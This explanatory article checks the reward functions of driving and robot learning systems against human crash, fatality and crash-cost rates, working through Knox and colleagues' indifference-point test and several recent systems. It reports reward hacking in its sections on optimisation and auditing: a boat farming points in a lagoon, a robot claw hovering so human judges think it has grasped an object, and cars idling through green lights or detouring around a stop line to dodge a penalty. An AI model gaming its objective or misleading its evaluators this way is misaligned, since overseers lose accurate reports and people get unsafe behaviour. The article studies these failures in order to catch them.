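# Using human crash and near-miss rates to check the reward functions and policies of driving systems and robots

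## What a reward function is and what a human baseline can check

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores each step. A training algorithm, the optimiser, adjusts the machine to increase its total score. Researchers train driving systems and robots this way. A reward function for driving has to weigh progress against damage, so the people who write it also decide, often without noticing, how many crashes to accept for a given amount of driving. Records of human driving offer an outside check on that decision. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and public agencies count the resulting deaths and many of the crashes.

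A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A reward function is the formula or model that scores each step of behaviour during training. The return is the sum of these scores over one trip or task. The optimiser searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trips the policy would produce.

### One kilometre, scored

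CARLA, an open driving simulator that dates from 2017, came with a reward function of five terms:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the car's progress towards its goal during the step, in metres, and Δv is its change in speed, in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk and the opposite lane.

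Each step lasts a tenth of a second. If the car starts from rest and gains 1 km/h in its first step, it moves about a centimetre, and most of its reward (0.05 of roughly 0.06 points) comes from the speed term. Once it cruises at 60 km/h, it covers 1.67 metres and earns 1.67 points per step. If it then swerves wholly into the opposite lane and wrecks itself, the lane term deducts 2 points, as much as the car earns in 0.12 seconds of cruising, and the damage term deducts 0.00002.

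In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) added up the rewards from each step for three versions of a 1 km drive. They left out discounting, the common practice of counting later rewards for less during training.

| Term | Car arrives | Car crashes halfway | Car stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Gain in speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
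| Leaving the lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |

Crashing halfway lowers the score because the car earns nothing for the second half of the distance, but the trip still scores 501 points more than staying parked. A policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes halfway on the tenth trip therefore has an expected return of 952.8, while one that arrives nine times in ten and stays parked on the tenth, perhaps because of ice, gets 902.7. A perfect optimiser will pick the crashing policy over the cautious one. On this damage scale, the damage coefficient would have to be about 25 million times larger before the wrecked car scored below the parked one.

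Designers do not have to write the coefficients by hand. A learned objective is a reward function or scoring model that an algorithm fits to data, such as human judgments or driving logs. For the drive above, people could look at pairs of trips and mark the better one, and the algorithm would search for weights that give the marked trip the higher return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, in which a designer writes a formula, trains a system, watches what it does and then edits the formula. Knox and colleagues point out that in traditional methods of learning a reward function, the algorithm learns only the weights, and a person still chooses what to measure. They also see no apparent way to evaluate a learned objective without already knowing the right one.

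### When the optimiser does its job

The CARLA arithmetic concerns hypothetical drives, but trained systems have often failed in the same way, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell a number of cases in *AI Finds A Way*. This kind of failure is usually called reward hacking. Often the system optimises the objective exactly as written, but the designers intended something else. In the best-known case, researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. Targets along the course give points and reappear after a while. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and did not need to finish the race, yet the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

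A similar result occurred with a simulated robot claw, even though people were judging its performance. They watched from a single camera angle and judged whether the claw had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies on the reward function of an earlier system called Roach. One of its terms rewards the car at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Traffic lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones, so some policies learned to sit through the green light and collect easy reward during the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, though the final policy still slowed down when it approached a green light. Jaeger and colleagues designed a replacement reward based only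 on the percentage of the route that the car completes. The car can earn 100 points in total, none of them for waiting, and a collision ends the run.

### Auditing the objective and auditing the policy

A driving system that crashes too often may have a bad objective, or training may have failed to reach a decent one. These problems need different fixes, so it helps to inspect the objective and the trained policy separately.

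A reward function can be audited without a trained system by computing the returns of two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and checking whether the returns match that ranking. Knox and colleagues did this with the crashed and the parked car for nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The returns are estimates based on assumed speeds and route lengths, but most of the gaps are so wide that other assumptions would be unlikely to reverse them. Their survey covers papers up to 2020, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still listed poorly shaped rewards as a pervasive limitation of the field.

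Reading the formula also shows what it leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting copies of it drive among each other. They deliberately left a penalty for running over a stop line out of their reward function because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. When they tested the policy in CARLA, where stop signs count, it often ran them, as a reader could have predicted from the list of terms. In recordings of 117 violations, 62 percent involved no other vehicle that the car had to respond to, and in another 24 percent the car did yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

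When a learned objective is a neural network, an auditor has no list of terms to read but can still run cases through it and compare its scores with what happens. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a paper on robots, flags a candidate behaviour when the learned model predicts a utility of at least 0.58, the actual utility when the robot carries out the behaviour is 0.42 or less, and the gap between the two is at least 0.20.

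The policy is harder to inspect than the reward function. The networks that Sisask and colleagues trained are small, at about 600,000 parameters, but nobody can tell from the parameters whether the car will stop at a red light. In practice, one has to run the policy and watch. The Tartu reward function penalises crossing a red light, and the term looks sensible as written. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations by hand and traced about 84 percent to a difference between their rule and CARLA's for cars that had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. In the other 16 percent, the car had steered into the oncoming lane, gone round the end of the stop line and driven through. The simulator draws the line only across the lane that enters the intersection, so this incurs no red-light penalty.

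An audit of the objective could have caught this only if the auditor also had the map. The formula penalises driving against the direction of the road. If that penalty applies in the oncoming lane, as its wording suggests, then at the coefficients used for testing a policy loses about half a point for two seconds there and a full point for crossing the red line. But the formula doesn't show that the line stops at the edge of the lane. Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from the boat race, where the lagoon and the reappearing targets caused the failure together with the score.

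Observing a policy can include experiments. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which two cars would meet at an intersection or roundabout, one of them behind a stop line. No cars collided, but the policy often got right of way wrong. The car on the main road yielded in 59 percent of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The cars were avoiding each other, and there was no sign that they used the stop lines.

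A sound objective also doesn't guarantee a sound policy. Jaeger and colleagues trained twice with the Roach reward, changing only the mini-batch size, which is the amount of experience the optimiser uses in each update. The resulting policies scored 34 and 2 on a driving benchmark with a maximum of 100. A policy can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as a deployed system pursuing goals at odds with those in its training objective.

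Reporting a policy's return next to its crash record helps show whether the crashes come from the reward function or the optimiser. Many crashes despite a high return suggest a flawed reward function, while a low return suggests that the optimiser fell short. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers for rewards that hint at how to drive, and only three of those papers reported the return.

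### Crash rates and human baselines

Both audits produce a number that needs a reference point. A human baseline is a measured rate or level of human performance used as that reference point. For example, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, and the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Whether that is good depends on how often people have such incidents.

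For crashes, the usual baseline is a rate, which is the number of events divided by the exposure, the amount of activity during which an event could have happened. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the US figures for 2024 as 39,345 deaths over 3.3 trillion vehicle miles, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles (one for every 84 million miles). The death count is the one in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which has since revised it slightly to 39,254.

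A count of deaths or crashes can mislead without the exposure. US road deaths fell by only 12 percent between 1976 and 2024, from 44,525. People drove much more in 2024, so the rate fell by 64 percent, from 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles. Operators of automated driving systems in the US must report certain crashes to the agency but do not have to report miles. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for the robotaxi company Waymo, note that nobody can compute a crash rate from those reports alone.

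Comparing two rates also requires that their numerators count the same kind of event. US death statistics count anyone who dies within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road. Incidents in the Gigaflow simulator include any collision or departure from the road, and occur once in more than 3 million simulated kilometres. That rate can't be compared directly with one death in 84 million miles.

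Researchers use human driving records as baselines partly because they are already available, from police reports, insurance claims, dash cameras and studies that put instruments in ordinary cars. The records are also useful because society has already responded to the levels of risk in them. Knox and colleagues use those responses to bracket an acceptable crash rate. US law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to drive, although they crash more per kilometre than any other age group, but forbids drunk driving, which Knox and colleagues take to be 37 times as risky. A tolerable crash rate presumably lies somewhere near or between the two. They can then compare it with a reward function's indifference point, the crash rate at which the function scores driving and refusing to drive equally. They call the bounds very rough, which seems right. A state may license teenagers because they have to learn at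 some point, so it might not accept the same crash rate from a commercial fleet.

A human baseline need not be the target. NHTSA's own chief counsel called the death figures "far too high" while announcing that they had dropped, and the agency has described the US rate as high relative to many peer nations. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between whether an automated system improves on the status quo and whether it drives as well as society expects of such a machine. The national rate is relevant to the first question. It includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, and it is also subject to selection effects because the drivers and crashes on record differ from those one wants to compare.

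A crash rate also covers little of what a reward function has to include. It counts distance and one kind of bad event, and leaves out comfort, delay and most of traffic law. When the Tartu policy detours around the red light with no oncoming traffic, it adds distance but no crash, so the crash rate does not penalize the detour.

The human baseline varies by year and by state. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the US rate rose from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts it at 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. Rates vary more between states, from an estimated 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico in 2025. A policy that caused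 one death per 80 million miles, a rate of 1.25, would have beaten the national average in 2021 but not in 2025. It would look safe in New Mexico but more than twice as deadly as the average driver in Massachusetts, where the rate was 0.57.

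## Reading an acceptable crash rate out of a reward function

Comparing a reward function with any of these human rates requires deriving a crash rate from the function. Ranking a crashed car against a parked one shows only which outcome the function prefers. Two of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues tested this way passed by ranking the crash lower, but a pass is weak evidence. A function can pass and still give a car that crashes on every fifth trip a higher expected return than a car that never leaves. Their next test, circulated in 2021 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, solves for the indifference point.

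### From three returns to a distance

The test uses the same three trips as the CARLA example, in which the car arrives, crashes halfway or stays parked. Call the returns G(success), G(crash) and G(idle), and suppose that they rank the trips sensibly, with the crash lowest and the arrival highest. Setting out is then a gamble that ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash otherwise. For some value of p, the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

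G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Driving and parking have equal expected returns when the car arrives on a fraction p of trips, and driving has the higher return when it arrives more often. Knox and colleagues illustrate the formula with returns of −10 for a crash, −5 for parking and 10 for an arrival. These give p = 0.25, so driving has the higher expected return if more than one trip in four succeeds.

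Human crash records count distance and not trips, so p needs converting. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a path length:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

With trips of 1 km, the example comes to 0.83 km per collision. A larger number means a stricter reward function.

The ratio p/(1 − p) equals [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(idle)], the loss from crashing relative to parking divided by the gain from arriving relative to parking. A heavier collision penalty increases only the loss, so for large penalties the distance grows in proportion to the penalty.

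### LeTS-Drive, worked in full

One of the two reward functions that passed the first test comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It contains only penalties. The car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second before it arrives and another 0.1 for every action that changes its speed. If it hits a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle at v metres per second, it loses 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points.

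Knox and colleagues took the average trip time (29.6 seconds) and the number of speed changes (18.2) from the system's published results. They assumed a 40-metre trip because the maps measure 40 by 40 metres. That gives an average speed of 1.35 metres per second, a brisk walk, and they assumed that any collision happens at that speed. The parked car loses one point per second until the 120-second time limit.

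| Term | Car arrives | Car crashes halfway | Car stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −29.6 | −14.8 | −120 |
| Changes of speed | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Collision | 0 | −2,326.2 | 0 |
| Return | −31.4 | −2,341.9 | −120 |

So p = (−120 + 2,341.9) / (−31.4 + 2,341.9) = 0.9617. That is about 25 successful trips per crash, and (25.1 + 0.5) × 0.04 km gives 1.02 km per collision. A parked car would outscore a moving one only if the moving car averaged less than that distance per collision, so a car that hit someone or something every 1.1 km would still score higher than a parked one.

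The paper gives −515.71 for the crash, which doesn't match its own formula. Leaving out the speed-squared term produces that figure (−15.71 − 500), which would give a p of 0.817 and only 0.2 km per collision. The published p of 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision both follow from −2,342, so the error seems to affect only the printed intermediate value.

The other reward function that passed comes from a 2018 system for crossing intersections. It gives −10 for a collision, +1 for getting across and −0.01 per time step. The returns are −10.1 for a crash, −1 for not crossing and 0.8 for a successful crossing, which makes p 0.835. With a path of about 20 metres, the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision.

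### Setting the distance against human drivers

Knox and colleagues took human drivers' rates of police-reported crashes per kilometre, by age group, from a 2017 report by Tefft for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which covers 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 50 to 60 had the fewest crashes per kilometre and those aged 16 to 17 the most. The factor of 37 for drunk driving comes from a 2007 case-control study by Peck and colleagues and applies to blood alcohol of 0.08 percent or more. Multiplying the rate for 16- to 17-year-olds by 37 gives a rough estimate for drunk drivers of that age. The estimate is rough partly because the multiplier may differ for teenagers.

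They plot these rates on a logarithmic scale without printing the values, but they write that the LeTS-Drive reward function would favour driving by a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. That implies the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km and the sober one about once every 75,000 km.

Other sources give quite different human crash rates. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for the United States and one crash per 24,800 km for San Francisco, the latter from a study of ride-hailing drivers. Much of that difference may reflect which crashes each source counts.

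Running the formula backwards shows what penalty would produce a given distance. For LeTS-Drive, with D as the desired number of kilometres per collision,

penalty = 104.29 + 88.58 × (D/0.04 − 0.5)

where 88.58 is the gain from arriving over staying parked, and 104.29 is the gap between the parked car's return and that of the crashed car before its penalty.

| Km per collision | Comparable human rate | Penalty needed |
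|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | None | 2,326 (as published) |
| 2,000 | Drunk 16- to 17-year-old, estimated | 4.4 million |
| 24,800 | San Francisco ride-hailing | 55 million |
| 100,000 | Somewhat safer than a sober 16- to 17-year-old | 221 million |
| 800,000 | US drivers, police-reported crashes | 1.8 billion |

It isn't obvious which row a designer should aim for. A sensible target is the crash rate at which society would rather have a driver off the road, which by Knox and colleagues' reasoning lies somewhere near or between the rates of the sober and the drunk teenager. The average driver, who crashes once in 800,000 km, values driving well above staying at home. If the indifference point were set at that rate, a policy exactly as safe as the average driver would gain nothing by driving. Even matching the most lenient human row would take a penalty 1,900 times the published one.

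The comparison is a little unfair to LeTS-Drive because its collisions happen at walking pace in a crowd, and many such bumps would never be reported to the police. But even if human drivers had nine unreported bumps for every reported crash, the gap between LeTS-Drive and the drunk teenager would still be a factor of 200.

### The survey and what it says about design

Knox and colleagues applied the test to papers from a survey of 19. The survey included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began, plus some from venues that specialise in automated driving. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily, they say, and wrote to the authors to fill in gaps. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a trip. A collision appears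 to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, so they applied the test to the other nine.

None of the nine reward functions had an indifference point as strict as the drunk teenager's crash rate. Seven have no indifference point because they score the crash above the parked car, so driving outscores parking even if every trip ends in a crash. The collision penalties are often tiny compared with the reward for moving. CIRL, a system from 2018, earns 60 points per tenth of a second at 60 km/h and loses 100 for hitting a vehicle. A 2020 system by Toromanoff and colleagues loses 1 point in a crash, as much as it earns in a tenth of a second at the desired speed.

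The papers behind these results date from 2017 to 2020, and most of their systems ran only in simulation. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers they did not study closely, but they judged from reading them that a similar proportion would fail.

The way designers chose the numbers may explain the pattern. Eight of the research teams described their process, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the behaviour looked satisfactory. A penalty chosen this way reflects what the training algorithm could handle at the time, and designers can choose it without working out how many crashes per kilometre it implies.

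The indifference test is one of eight sanity checks in the paper. Failing any of four of them means that the reward function has a fault:

- It contains unsafe shaping, meaning extra rewards that hint at how to drive and can change which policy comes out best.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order to nearly everyone.
- Its indifference point is far from what people accept.
- Trained policies find a loophole in it.

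The other four are warnings: an outcome that people care about is missing, two terms count the same outcome, the designers tuned the function by trial and error, or the publication leaves out part of the problem. Shaping was common, with clear cases in 13 of the 19 papers. For instance, one function penalised every lane change, which also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

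### How much depends on the assumptions

The weakest input is the score for refusing to drive. LeTS-Drive's parked car gets −120 because Knox and colleagues counted 120 seconds of parked time. If refusing means that the operator never sends the car out, a score of 0 seems more natural. But a successful trip scores −31.4, so driving would then always score worse than refusing, even for a car that cannot crash. A reward function made only of penalties gives no value to arriving, and whether it looks reckless or far too timid depends on the score for not driving.

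Between these cases, the indifference point falls as the time limit grows, from 3.2 km per collision with a 60-second limit to 0.14 km with a 10-minute limit. Assuming a long wait is more faithful to LeTS-Drive's training, because the algorithm discards trips that run out of time and never treats the limit as the end of a trip. A car that waited for more than 39 minutes would score lower than the one that crashed.

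According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle may earn more reward by driving into it than by waiting, once the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the collision penalty. LeTS-Drive's collision penalty is about 500 points at very low speed, so the car earns more reward by colliding if it would otherwise need more than about eight minutes to arrive.

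Knox and colleagues used a score of 0 for refusal in one case, a highway task in which stopping would be dangerous. Using 0 in every case changes the category of only one system in their survey, LeTS-Drive. All seven functions that failed the first test still fail, because they give the crashed car a positive return. The intersection system moves from 0.11 to 0.26 km per collision.

We can also see LeTS-Drive's leniency without considering a parked car. A crash scores about 2,310 points lower than an arrival, and each second of delay subtracts 1 point. The expected return therefore rises whenever the car can save a second by accepting an extra crash risk of less than 1 in 2,310. Few people would accept that risk of hitting a pedestrian to save a second.

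Path length matters most when the score depends on speed. If LeTS-Drive's trips were 80 metres long and took the same time, the car would hit things at twice the speed, and the indifference point would rise from 1.02 to 7 km. At 20 metres it would fall to 0.2 km. Both are far below 2,000 km. In many other reward functions, the car earns points in proportion to distance and a parked car scores 0. Path length then cancels out of the formula, and the indifference point is the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre.

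Knox and colleagues leave out discounting because they consider it part of the training method, not the task. LeTS-Drive did not discount. Most of the other systems multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, which changes the intersection system's figure from 0.11 to about 0.14 km. On long trips, discounting makes a distant crash matter less. With discounting, at 60 km/h and ten steps per second, the distance reward in CARLA's reward function is worth about 166 points at departure for a full kilometre and about 159 for a trip that ends halfway. Without discounting, the figures are 1,000 and 500.

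### Whether a heavy penalty prevents learning

An untrained policy crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 221 million points, staying parked may score higher than driving with the current policy, and the car may then never move and never improve. Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is a serious one for anyone who has to train a system.

The problem can appear at much smaller penalties. Cornelisse and colleagues describe it for a reward function that gives 1 point for reaching a goal and deducts 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Early in training, an agent that acts at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal. The algorithm's estimate of future reward becomes too low, so it makes actions such as accelerating less likely, and the agent can freeze. They address this by keeping the agent's behaviour random enough for long enough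 that it reaches some goals. Alternatively, the simulator can remove an agent when it crashes without deducting points, so that the agent loses only its chance at the goal.

Knox and colleagues respond that choosing a lenient penalty confuses defining the task with teaching it. How bad a crash is does not depend on how well the car currently drives, so the true reward function should stay fixed. Designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Once the weight reaches that value, the best policies are again those that are best under the true reward function.

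This seems right in principle, but the paper does not test it and lists a demonstration as future work. The algorithm would also have very little to learn from, because a policy that crashes once per 100,000 km on 40-metre trips incurs the penalty only once in 2.5 million trips. Simulation on the scale of Gigaflow would help, since its 1.6 billion km of training would contain 16,000 crashes at that rate.

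### Three reward functions from 2025 and 2026

The reward function of Cornelisse and colleagues gives 1 for an arrival, 0 for a parked car, and −0.75 for a car that crashes halfway and stops there. Driving therefore scores the same as staying parked at 0.75 successful trips per crash, or 1.25 path lengths per collision, counting the half-trip before the crash. Their trips last at most nine seconds, or 125 metres at 50 km/h, so the two options score the same at one collision every 0.16 km.

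Their simulator is more forgiving because it lets an agent continue to its goal after a crash. If a contact counts once, a trip with one collision and an arrival scores 0.25, which beats staying parked. Discounting changes that ranking here. At their discount factor of 0.99 per step, the penalty for a crash halfway through a full nine-second trip outweighs the reward for reaching the goal when both are discounted to departure, and the total falls to about −0.07.

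The reward function can still suit its purpose. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted simulated traffic for testing other driving systems, and such traffic mainly has to avoid accidental crashes that would spoil the test. The trained agents also did far better than the indifference point. Excluding agents that started next to their goals, 0.5 percent collided and 0.6 percent left the road. But Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that the agents crash about once every 30 minutes, which is only 50 km even at 100 km/h.

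The Tartu policy is a more important case because Sisask and colleagues eventually want to put it in a real car. It gains 0.25 points per waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. It loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. C varies between 0 and 1 during training, so that the simulated traffic contains both careful and careless drivers, and the researchers set it to 1 for testing. With C at 1 and a speed limit of 50 km/h, the policy gains 3.6 points per kilometre and loses 2.39 per collision at that speed, so the indifference point is 0.66 km per collision. Some small terms for lane-keeping and movement would lower it slightly. Raising the indifference point to 100,000 km per collision would take a penalty of 360,000 points.

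Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a driving policy from recorded drives and tested it on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. Their reward function scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch with a collision or a serious departure from the road scores −5, and nothing after it counts. A perfect stretch at the speed limit scores about 27.5 if each of its 32 steps earns the full point, as the formula suggests. A truck that drives perfectly for one stretch and crashes in the next scores about 24, while a parked truck scores 0. Driving scores higher than parking unless more than about 85 percent of stretches end in a crash.

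Besides using the reward function, Selim and colleagues train that system's policy to imitate the recorded drivers and penalise it for manoeuvres that the recordings do not support. These extra terms may be much of the reason the truck drives safely, but they aren't in the reward function, so the test cannot account for them.

### Why lenient rewards can still produce careful drivers

Gigaflow, whose reward terms Sisask and colleagues took as their model, went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. If the Tartu version is any guide, its reward function would still have favoured driving over parking at a crash rate millions of times higher. The indifference point is the worst crash rate at which driving still beats parking, and below that rate every avoided crash continues to raise the return. Even a small penalty is enough to make avoiding a crash worthwhile when it takes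 only light braking.

The Tartu experiment offers some direct evidence, because each simulated car had its own penalties. Pairs in which both cars had a collision penalty (C) below 0.1 made up 1 percent of pairs but 8 percent of collisions. Cars with very low road-edge penalties left the road more often, but the rate stopped falling above a coefficient of 0.25, so the remaining errors apparently had other causes.

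The crash rate also depends on other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies among copies of themselves, some with a simple reward based on goals, collisions and leaving the road, and others with added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Both kinds of policy rarely caused collisions among their own copies, but caused them more often among cars that followed a standard rule-based driving model. Each policy's reward function was the same in both kinds of traffic, so the reward function cannot by itself determine the crash rate.

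A lenient indifference point matters most when the car cannot continue safely. On ice, in thick fog or with a failing sensor, better driving may not reduce the risk enough, and the choice is between continuing and stopping. A human driver can decide to stay at home, but a perfect optimiser with an indifference point of 0.66 km per collision would keep driving in almost any conditions.

### Use of the test since publication

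The test has not become routine. Abouelazm and colleagues searched the literature for ways to validate a reward function and found only the eight sanity checks. They consider these hard to apply by hand, particularly the search for unintended behaviour the function might encourage. They suggest starting from software that generates dangerous traffic situations. None of the three recent papers above cites Knox and colleagues or gives an indifference point.

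Researchers more often judge a reward function by training with it and counting crashes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) does this for a reward function with a graded measure of risk. In dense simulated traffic, the full version cut the collision rate from 61.9 to 38.8 percent. The new terms helped, but the collision rate depends on the quality of the training as well as the reward function, and comparing two versions doesn't show whether the penalty in either version is large enough.

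The objection about manual work applies less to the indifference point than to the search for loopholes, because calculating the indifference point takes only the returns from three drives and a path length. A designer with a simulator could write a script that runs the drives and recalculates the indifference point after every change to the reward weights. The same script would work on a learned objective.

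## Weighing crashes by severity and cost

The indifference point gives every collision the same weight, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a death. Most recorded crashes are closer in severity to a scraped bumper. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), US police reported 6.18 million crashes in 2024, and fewer than 1 in 100 killed anyone.

| Severity | Crashes in 2024 | Miles driven per crash |
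|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 737,000 |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 90.8 million |
| All | 6,180,241 | 533,000 |

Suppose a robotaxi fleet matched these human crash rates except that it had half as many property-damage crashes and twice as many fatal ones. Its overall crash rate would be 36 percent lower than the human rate.

The table counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. A summary by the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, lists 10.9 million vehicles in those 6.18 million crashes, so the average vehicle is in a crash about every 300,000 miles. Strictly, a single car's reward function should be compared with this per-vehicle rate, but it is less than twice the per-crash rate, and most published reward functions are off by far more. The property-damage count is too low because many minor crashes are never reported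 to the police.

### A separate check for each severity

Some reward functions give a fixed reward for each mile driven and 0 for staying parked. For these, dividing the penalty for each kind of crash by the reward per mile gives the number of miles whose reward offsets one such crash. This distance can then be compared with the average number of miles people drive between crashes of the same severity.

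A reward function with a single collision penalty has only one break-even distance, the miles per crash at which driving and staying parked score the same. If the designer sets it at 737,000 miles, the human figure for property damage, a car with a fatal crash every 740,000 miles still scores higher by driving, though its fatal crash rate is about 123 times the human rate. If the designer sets it at 90.8 million miles, the human figure for fatal crashes, a car that scrapes a bumper every 90 million miles scores higher by staying parked.

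Five of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues describe in detail give every collision the same penalty, two have no collision term, and three vary the penalty by speed, damage or what the car hits. One of the five, a 2020 design by Wang and colleagues, gives −50 for a collision and the same for running out of time. CIRL, one of the three that vary the penalty, deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree or a pole.

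Even a penalty that rises with speed may rise too slowly. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the collision penalty before scaling is 0.5 + 0.5 v/v_max, where v is the car's speed and v_max its top speed. From a tenth of top speed to top speed, the penalty less than doubles, while the energy of the impact rises a hundredfold. Leaving the road always scores −1 on the same scale, so swerving off the road is penalized more than hitting another car at any speed below top speed.

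Crash rates alone are not enough to determine how large each penalty should be. Fatal crashes are 123 times rarer than property-damage crashes, but this ratio doesn't measure how much worse they are.

### Putting every outcome in money

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all outcomes in money. Their financial utility function would score a trip by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone it affects. The designer could then add up the terms without inventing weights. Researchers have already used money as the objective for reinforcement learning in stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system that used it, and they only sketch the idea.

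A death has no market price, so one proposal is to use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current US value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The method and the 2012 starting value of $9.1 million come from the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), and the department has since adjusted the value for prices and real incomes.

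Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 value, $11.6 million. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected cost of deaths is then 1.2 × $11.6 million / 100 million, or about 14 cents per mile. Newer figures barely change it:

| Deaths per 100 million miles | Value of a statistical life | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (rounded) | $11.6 million (2020) | 13.9 cents |
| 1.19 (2024) | $13.7 million (2024) | 16.3 cents |
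| 1.10 (2025, estimated) | $14.2 million (2025) | 15.6 cents |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026, estimated) | $14.2 million (2025) | 14.5 cents |

The last two death rates are estimates from NHTSA (2026). The value of a statistical life rose by 22 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the lower death rates offset most of that increase.

Injuries and damage roughly double the total. NCDOT, North Carolina's transportation department, publishes costs per crash in 2024 dollars, which it derives from federal values. Multiplying them by the national crash counts gives a rough cost per mile:

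| Severity | Cost per crash | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | $12,894,000 | 14.2 cents |
| Non-fatal injury (average) | $220,000 | 11.2 cents |
| Property damage only | $15,100 | 2.0 cents |
| All | | 27.5 cents |

On these figures, a fatal crash costs about 850 times as much as a property-damage crash. The injury average covers a wide range, from $149,000 for a crash with a possible injury to $760,000 for one with a serious injury. Police use these broad categories, while doctors grade injuries from 0 to 6 on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, uses the medical scale because its extra detail makes the cost estimates more accurate.

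NCDOT's cost estimate for a fatal crash looks low. It uses federal values from January 2018 and is below the 2024 value of a single statistical life, although the average fatal crash kills 1.08 people. At the 2024 value, the deaths alone would come to $14.8 million per crash.

The kind of cost a designer picks also matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* quotes a federal estimate of $340 billion a year for the economic cost of crashes. Divided by the miles driven in 2024, that is only about 10 cents per mile. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* warns against using economic losses to value future safety measures, because they leave out what people would pay to live longer and in better health. The same warning applies to reward functions, because they have to weigh future harm.

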